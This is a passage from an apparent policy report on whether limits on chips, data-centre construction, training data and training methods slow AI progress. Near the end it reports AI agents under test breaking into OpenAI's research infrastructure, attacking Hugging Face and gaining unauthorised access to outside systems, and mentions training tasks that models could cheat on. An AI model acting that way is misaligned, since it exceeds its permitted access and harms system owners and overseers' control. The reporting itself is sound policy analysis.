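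The model's developers say that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Their median date for full coding automation moved by three to five years between their earlier model and this one, mainly because they changed how they modelled the automation of research. The difference between two runs of one model is probably more reliable than the dates in either run, but the estimated delay can also change with the starting point, as the forecast for mid-2028 illustrates.

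More tests on families of models trained with the same methods would help settle how time horizons grow. If the AI Futures developers are right, each tenfold increase in training compute should multiply the time horizon by a larger factor among more capable models. Whitfill and colleagues found that this factor stayed constant or fell slightly, but the models they tested were much weaker than today's.

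Evidence on labour has to come from the speed of algorithmic progress. If AI does a growing share of research while compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency should also grow at a steady rate in the model by Whitfill and colleagues but accelerate in the AI Futures Model. METR's doubling time has recently shortened, which fits acceleration, but faster compute growth or easier doublings could also be the cause. A company could test the law itself by giving randomly chosen research teams a tenth of the usual experiment compute and measuring whether they find improvements about 2.5 times more slowly.

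## Real limits on compute: chip export controls and data-centre moratoria

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy. This is the largest real test of limiting one input to AI progress. Chinese developers can still hire researchers, collect data and improve their methods. But the controls do not apply to American companies, which have kept scaling up, so China's experience mainly shows how well followers cope with scarce chips and is weaker evidence about a cap that applies to everyone.

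### From the first controls to the halt in H200 sales

The 2022 rules barred exports of chips that exceeded limits on computing speed and on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it in China until the US government tightened the limits in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a much lower computing speed. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences to export the H20, and in July it said it would grant them.

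In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100. The next month the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such exports with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. Chips that passed through the United States also faced a 25% tariff.

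Few of these chips reached mainland China. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first limited deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports (both figures are from Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters).

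On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong, since it works out to only $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may have booked many of the sales in other quarters or not at all, or the stock may be smaller than reported.

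Export controls on chips were eased in January 2026, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, so the easing did not show what happens when such a restriction ends.

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote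 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so the rule's effects will not appear before 2027.

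### Chinese developers' compute

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues surveyed the world's large AI computing clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). About 75% of the computing power in their dataset was in the United States and 15% in China, although the dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total.

The difference also appears in individual training runs. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute next to scores on its capabilities index:

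| Model | Country | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
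| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute if the GPT-5 estimate is roughly right. It also used little more than a quarter of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier.

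Chinese training runs also grew slowly. Estimated training compute rose by less than half between DeepSeek's May 2025 model and Kimi K2.5, yet the index score rose six points. OpenAI's score rose seven points over a similar eight-month period, from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro. Chinese developers thus nearly kept pace, although they were following models that already existed.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how a developer can reduce the chip time needed for training. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each word fragment, which reduces the number of operations. Multiplying 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion word fragments of training text gives the 3.3 × 10^24 operations in the table. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while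 waiting for data over the H800's slow links.

Chinese developers have nevertheless complained of a shortage of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem. In its report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company said the model had narrower world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Such statements carry some weight because a company gains little by admitting weakness, but a developer that wants the controls lifted has a reason to complain.

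### How far behind they are

Most measurements of the gap are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers made the strongest of these models in 2026, so the open-weight gap is a reasonable proxy for the Chinese gap.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score. The average difference was 8 index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months. The four-month lag is therefore short partly because the test is lenient.

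Government institutes have tested particular models:

| Tester | Chinese model | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long simulated cyberattacks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Several fields combined | About 8 months |
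| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | About 6 months |

The cyber results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's earlier internal tests of models from most of 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warns against extending the result to other abilities and does not predict that open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

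The other results come from CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

These lags may be underestimates, because developers can tune models to public benchmarks and leading American companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the outside companies that run open models for the private tests run them badly.

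### Did the controls work?

People who think the controls failed can point to the small gap between Chinese and American models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot, beat leading American models in one ranking of front-end coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) wrote that it had "all but erased" the American lead. But narrow rankings can mislead, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models in preliminary cyber tests.

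Defenders of the controls reply that without them the gap would be smaller, or China would lead. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the earlier estimates of catch-up progress allow a rough check. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute should lag by about 7 to 10 months. The measured lags of 4 to 8 months are close to that, so a small gap is compatible with a serious shortage of compute. The check is not fully independent, because Scher tested his catch-up rate on Chinese Qwen models.

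The controls are also only one possible cause of the shortage. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and could not have paid for a cluster as large as the American ones from that revenue. Lack of money is a less convincing explanation for Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance.

Several sources of compute made the export controls less restrictive in practice than on paper. DeepSeek's parent company had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began, and the H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 were legal when Nvidia sold them. Smugglers also brought chips into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate is almost 70 times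 the number of chips DeepSeek reported using for V3.

Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad may matter even more. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Not all of that revenue would have come from chips serving Chinese companies, but even the lower figure is more than four times Nvidia's licensed sales to China at their latest quarterly rate.

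The new threshold still permits a lot of computation. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year, more than the estimated total for training Kimi K2.5.

These leaks mean that the Chinese record probably understates how much a tight limit on chips would slow development. Chinese developers can also learn from their rivals by reading published research and training on the outputs of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for such training. Chip controls don't stop developers from learning in these ways, but a cap that also bound American companies would limit how much they could learn.

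The long-run effect of export controls may depend on China's own chip production. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Beijing has since held back about three times that many H200s, accepting a shortage now to give domestic chipmakers customers. A restriction can therefore help a new supplier grow outside its reach, an effect that the production functions discussed earlier leave out.

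The controls have not stopped Chinese progress. The evidence is consistent with a delay of some months in China, but we cannot tell from it how much of that delay is due to the controls rather than to money, experience and Beijing's own import limits. There is also no sign that the controls slowed AI worldwide. Nvidia said the November rule would not affect its total revenue because other customers were waiting for its chips. Those chips will be used to train and run models elsewhere.

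### Limits on building data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States, including projects already under way. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The ban would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing AI's economic gains with workers, and protecting communities and electricity customers from the costs of data centres. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

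In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, the sponsors present the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but it does not limit training runs, research or the use of existing data centres. Its effect would depend largely on the word "upgrading", which the bill does not define. If upgrading includes replacing old chips with new ones, American computing capacity would hardly grow. If it does not, owners could keep adding computing power at existing sites as chips became more efficient.

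The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Very few countries, if any, would qualify at first, since the United States itself has not passed such laws.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported. Neither version has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it acts first.

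States and towns have gone further. Keegan (2026), in *Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduce data center moratorium bill*, reports that legislators in at least 11 states had proposed pauses on construction by early 2026. A Vermont bill would pause it until July 2030, and a New York bill would stop new centres above 20 megawatts for three years. The governor of Texas, which has more than 400 data centres, paused new connections to the power grid during an energy audit. His successor promised a statewide moratorium, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article from an outlet that campaigns against data centres.

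On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them. Few measures were outright bans. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that the most common kind capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and that some lasted only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A measure can meet voters' main concerns without slowing AI, because those concerns were electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction, as Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

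### What a construction freeze in one country restricts

A 25-megawatt site is small by industry standards, but it could hold about 18,000 H100s, each drawing roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. At 40% of their top speed, these chips could perform the operations estimated for GPT-5's training in under four months. The site would also have many times the 1,000 H100s that Barnett projects for the median training innovation in 2028. Local caps of this kind therefore obstruct the largest clusters but not most experiments.

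Developers can also build somewhere else. A town's ban moves a project to the next county, and a state's ban moves it to another state, with some delay. The tallies of the November votes cover measures and voters, not how much computing capacity the measures delayed or sent abroad. Slade and colleagues describe newly elected governors as a threat to the 41% of American data centres that still await construction, but that figure does not measure how much construction would be delayed.

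The effect of a national data-centre freeze on the world's computing power depends heavily on where the chips go instead. Suppose the United States has 75 of the world's 100 units of AI computing power, and that without a freeze every country's stock would triple in a year, bringing the total to 300. If the United States stopped building data centres and nobody else bought the chips it would have used, the total would be 150. If other countries bought and installed all of them, the total would still be 300, and the US share would fall from 75% to 25%.

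The export clause in Sanders's bill is meant to keep AI development from moving abroad, which could be the bill's main effect without the clause. With it, the bill comes much closer to the compute freezes in the forecasting models, whose estimated delays ranged from about one to nine years. The actual effect would probably fall between these two extremes, because other countries would need time to find enough power and buildings, and China would keep making its own chips either way.

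A freeze would make existing American data centres more valuable. According to National Law Review, owners of operating sites would face less competition and might charge higher rents, which would favour companies that already hold large amounts of compute. Those companies would have to divide a fixed stock of compute between customers and research. If customer demand kept growing, research could lose compute even though no law had restricted research, unless companies prioritised their next models over current sales.

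## Limits on training data: opt-outs, licensing and filtering

Unlike chips, text costs almost nothing to copy, so an owner can refuse permission for new copies but can rarely take back those that developers already hold. Most existing limits on training data have aims other than slowing AI. Website owners and authors want payment or control over their work, and safety researchers want to keep certain dangerous knowledge out of models. Their efforts still provide evidence on whether withholding data can slow progress in general or only remove particular abilities.

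### How much text website owners have withheld

A website owner can ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked these files for 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets. It counted text as restricted if its site shut out the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. Restricted text made up about 1% of the datasets' tokens (words or word fragments) in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. For the largest sites, the share reached 20–33%.

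This measure overstates the loss to any one developer. On the largest sites in one of the datasets, owners blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 26% of the tokens but Meta's from only 4%. Many more sites restrict crawling in their terms of service. These restrictions covered 45% of the same dataset, but most crawlers ignore them.

In October 2026 a much larger audit covered 3.4 million sites in five European countries. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. These percentages look lower than the earlier ones because every site counts equally, whether it belongs to a small shop or a national newspaper. Popular sites opted out about 4 to 13 times as often as the rest. News publishers are the extreme case. About 75% of those studied in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative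 AI* (2025) blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

A few companies can change these totals quickly. Shoptet, a platform for building online shops, added a line refusing AI training to most of its customers' sites in August or September 2026. That default setting accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Where site owners had to switch on a similar setting themselves, at most 2.1% did.

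Opt-outs also change the mix of text that remains. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), reputable news sites kept adding blocks on AI crawlers between 2023 and 2025, while misinformation sites mostly did not. A developer that obeys every opt-out therefore loses a larger share of reliable news than of misinformation.

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. *terms.txt* (2026) describes how the network company Cloudflare caught Perplexity, an AI search company, fetching pages in August 2025 from sites that had disallowed its crawler. Cloudflare can block crawlers inside its own network, which carries over 16% of internet traffic according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether they want crawlers blocked. These blocks don't appear in the files that Lawenda collected, so his figures may understate how much text crawlers can't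 reach.

Even an effective block mainly affects new text. Common Crawl, whose public archive supplies much of the text used for training, follows robots.txt when it collects a page, but the archive may still contain pages from sites that opted out later. Like a freeze on new chips, a wave of opt-outs therefore limits additions to the supply more than it reduces what developers already have.

### Court rulings and licensing

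In the European Union, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has opted out in machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. It is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

On 3 November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court supported this reading in a case between a Hungarian publisher and Google, writing that the exception permits training language models (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). His opinion does not bind the court. He also advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Society for Computers & Law, *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news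 articles*). The judgment may therefore not settle whether the exception covers training.

American law is less settled. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) lists two rulings from June 2025 in which California judges sided with AI developers. One judge found that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but refused to excuse Anthropic's downloads from pirate websites. The other ruled for Meta in a case brought by thirteen authors but wrote that such copying would often be illegal and that companies would generally need to pay.

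In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled the other way for the first time, holding that a start-up, ROSS Intelligence, had no right to train a legal search tool on summaries written by a competing service's editors. The tool only returned existing passages from judgments, and the court left open whether training a generative model is fair use (Mondaq, *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*). It did recognise a developing market for licensing the summaries as training data, whereas the two California judges had refused to count lost fees from such licensing as harm (Baker Botts, 2026, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*). As of early November, a New York court had not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use, in a case where publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

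So far these disputes have made text more expensive but not unavailable. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement is less than Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in a single quarter. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that compensating the people who wrote the training text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. Probably only the leading companies could pay such sums, so compulsory licensing might change who trains large models more than how fast the best ones improve. An order to stop using the text altogether would restrict developers much more.

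### Training without the withheld text

Researchers have measured how honoring opt-outs affects performance by training the same model with and without the withheld text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) call the difference in performance the data compliance gap in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every document whose site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version.

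On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained on all the text averaged 42.5% and the compliant one 42.8%. A third model, trained without any text from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from one test, and it averaged about 0.3 points lower on the other nine. Both gaps are close to zero, but models this small score near the level of guessing on some of these tests, which leaves little room for a loss to appear.

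The compliant model did worse on facts drawn from tables and lists, and on false claims written to deceive language models. To look for gaps in specialist knowledge, Fan and colleagues took a compliant model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the withheld text from one field:

| Withheld text put back | Test | Score without it | Score with it |
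|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions on Reuters articles | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Medicine | Questions on biomedical research | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Medicine | Public health and science claims | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| Mathematics and science | School and college science | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Only medicine showed a consistent gain, but it was a small one, about two points, and it mostly disappeared in a shorter version of the experiment.

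One reason for the small losses is that other sites republish the same material. Filtering out the *New York Times* site reduced the share of documents that shared a long passage with one of the newspaper's pages by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%.

The experiment also tested a change in the mix of text more than a shortage of it. Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, far fewer than either collection contained, so neither ran out of text. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would grow with larger models or as more owners opt out.

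Kandpal and colleagues tested a much stricter limit, using only text in the public domain or under an open licence. Their dataset, the Common Pile, contains eight terabytes of text from 30 kinds of source, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion, and compared them with models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, that had used unlicensed text.

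The first model beat its rivals, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on academic knowledge and especially on code. It lagged on everyday common sense, probably because openly licensed text contains few personal blogs or hobby sites. The second model was competitive with Llama 2.

However, Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, and data selection has improved since then, so better preparation of the licensed text may explain part of the result. A fairer comparison used smaller models that differed only in their data, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, scored higher on most of the tests, though the model trained on the licensed collection did better on the two closest to school and university subjects.

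Both of the larger models were also small by current standards. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the second took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/700 of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, outperformed the second model on most tests. These experiments show that openly licensed text is enough to train a competent small model, but they didn't test the scale at which a shortage of text would matter most.

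### Substitutes for missing text

Developers who run short of text can train on what they have more than once. Kandpal and colleagues needed up to six passes over some sources for their run of 1 trillion tokens. Their longer run went through the same mixture about twice, which brought some sources to 16 passes. The model remained competitive, but the researchers expected diminishing returns from so much repetition and thought a better mixture would have improved the results. With the same proportions, a run as long as Qwen3 8B's would need almost 300 passes over those sources. Repetition can therefore stretch a supply of text severalfold but is unlikely to replace a collection many times larger.

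Developers can also use synthetic data, which is text written by a model. They can have a strong model explain a subject, rewrite scarce documents or produce worked exercises, and then train a new model on the results. This can undo an opt-out, because a model that has learned from a withheld article can restate its facts in other words. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text from their collection because nobody has established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence.

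Like distillation, training on text written by a stronger model works best for developers who are catching up, because those at the frontier have no stronger model to use. Their synthetic data have to draw on something else that adds information, such as a program that tests whether an answer is right.

Reinforcement learning can use such tests in mathematics and programming without anyone having to write out the solutions. But in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the gains from this training approached a limit. A model also needs to train on enough ordinary text to start finding correct answers.

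The method also cannot supply facts that a model is unable to work out by reasoning. Researchers learn about a drug's side effects through trials, for example, and a model that was not trained on the results cannot deduce them. Withholding medical journals is therefore likely to have a more lasting effect than withholding mathematics textbooks.

### Removing one subject before training

Safety researchers have tried to exploit this dependence on facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training set by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

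The filter removed about the same share of the training set as opt-outs did in Fan and colleagues' study, but it had a far greater effect on what the model knew about the chosen subject. Filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology, in which they could not compare the possible answers. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The filter removed the subject wherever it appeared, while opt-outs remove only particular websites and leave copies of the same facts elsewhere.

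The effect was also hard to reverse. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can download the model can undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted relearning the missing biology after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as the alternatives withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

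That resistance has only been tested against modest attacks. Each took about 17 hours on two chips, and the 300 million tokens used are less than a thousandth of the original training set. The filtered models could also use hazardous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An added safeguard reduced this ability, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The benchmark covers only harmless facts related to the danger, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

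O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology, written by another model, to the training data. They expected it to mislead their models further, but it often raised the scores on hazardous topics. They suspect it made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

More precise filters can have larger effects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed whole documents from the training data for some models and only the medical words and phrases for others. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical articles as well as the phrase-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The phrase-filtered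 models scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

Both kinds of filter worked better as models grew. If that continues, larger training runs will not by themselves overcome a filter. If efficiency tripled each year, a 7,000-fold gap in compute would take about eight years to close, which is longer than any of the delays calculated earlier for a fixed cap. But the delay would apply only to the filtered subject, and only to developers who choose or are forced to use the filter.

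### When a limit on data would slow general progress

A limit on data can hold back AI as a whole only if it makes text scarce for the largest models. If developers use each text once and increase model size and data together, as the Chinchilla study recommends, training compute grows roughly with the square of the amount of text. Losing 8% of the text would then make the largest training run the text can support about 15% smaller. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so developers would reach that limit about five weeks sooner. Losing half the text would bring it forward by about ten months, and losing nine-tenths by nearly three years.

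These figures describe when text runs out. The delay to AI itself would be shorter if substitutes worked and longer if the missing text was unusually valuable. The figures still suggest that today's opt-outs do little to slow AI overall. A rule that allowed only openly licensed text could have a large effect, because developers already had to repeat such text to train a small model. To work, the rule would have to cover the copies that companies already hold and the output of models trained on them. Inspectors would find compliance harder to check than the number of chips, because a whole training collection fits on a few disks.

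Even then, progress would slow least in mathematics and programming, because models can train on problems with checkable answers. These are also the skills that matter most for automating AI research. A government could instead try to filter out text about machine learning. The biology experiments suggest that a model could still use research papers supplied during a task, so the filter would probably weaken models' unaided recall more than it would hinder AI researchers.

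## Limits on training methods and research: the laboratory pauses of 2026 and proposed bans

Training methods are harder to restrict than chips, which inspectors can count, or text, which its owners can withhold. Any company that knows a method can use it on computers it already has. The closest thing to a trial of a limit on methods came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped using one method, reinforcement learning, on some of their models for days or weeks at a time. They wanted to repair their security after AI agents under test had broken into outside computer systems, and neither company was trying to slow AI as a whole.

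### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down a computing service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

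OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

OpenAI began rolling out its next release, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the restart. It had built the model on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release date is little evidence of how much the pause slowed OpenAI, because the run it had held back was for later versions of Astra, and any delay would appear in those. OpenAI had also delayed parts of the work on GPT-6 Astra itself, after finding on 7 August that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot calculate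 how late the model was, because its intended release date was unclear, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more direct measure, the number of chips allotted to reinforcement learning. The total fell sharply after 20 July. Until 6 August, most of the chips still training Astra-class models were used to test the new safety and security measures. From 7 August, OpenAI allowed work on Astra only in more secure computing environments. In the following week, the number of chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been allotted about a quarter of the chips beforehand and the total fell by only about 2%.

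The August restriction therefore moved most of the chips to other work. Some of the rise may have come from other projects recovering from the July shutdown, though OpenAI also had anecdotal reports of researchers finding new uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. The figures count chips, not the value of the work done on them. Experiments on other models can still teach researchers how to train the next Astra, but they do not directly improve the current one.

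Some of the slowdown continued after the pause ended. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. If that applied to all of a company's compute, and its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, the company would need about eight weeks of growth to make up the loss. The actual delay is shorter because the monitoring covers only some of the compute, but the permanent safeguards could still delay development more than the two-week pause did.

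### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. After incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, the company stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring a model's attempts. Anthropic also suspended outside tests of the unreleased models' hacking abilities. The pause did not cover lower-risk environments or pretraining. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring software.

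Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that Fable 5.1 had almost certainly finished training some time earlier and spent the last few weeks being cleared for release. The pause could have delayed Opus 5.5, but its release date alone cannot show whether it did.

The company had made larger changes in the spring, before these incidents. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments used to train its main models. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or tasks on which models could cheat. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning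 to their old work.

These measures temporarily restricted research labour as well as a training method. But they may also have improved later training, because models learn bad habits from faulty tasks, and this improvement may have made up for some of the lost time. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, an earlier stage of development, for its next model. The effect of that delay will not be visible until the model appears.

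### The September pause and a shelved model

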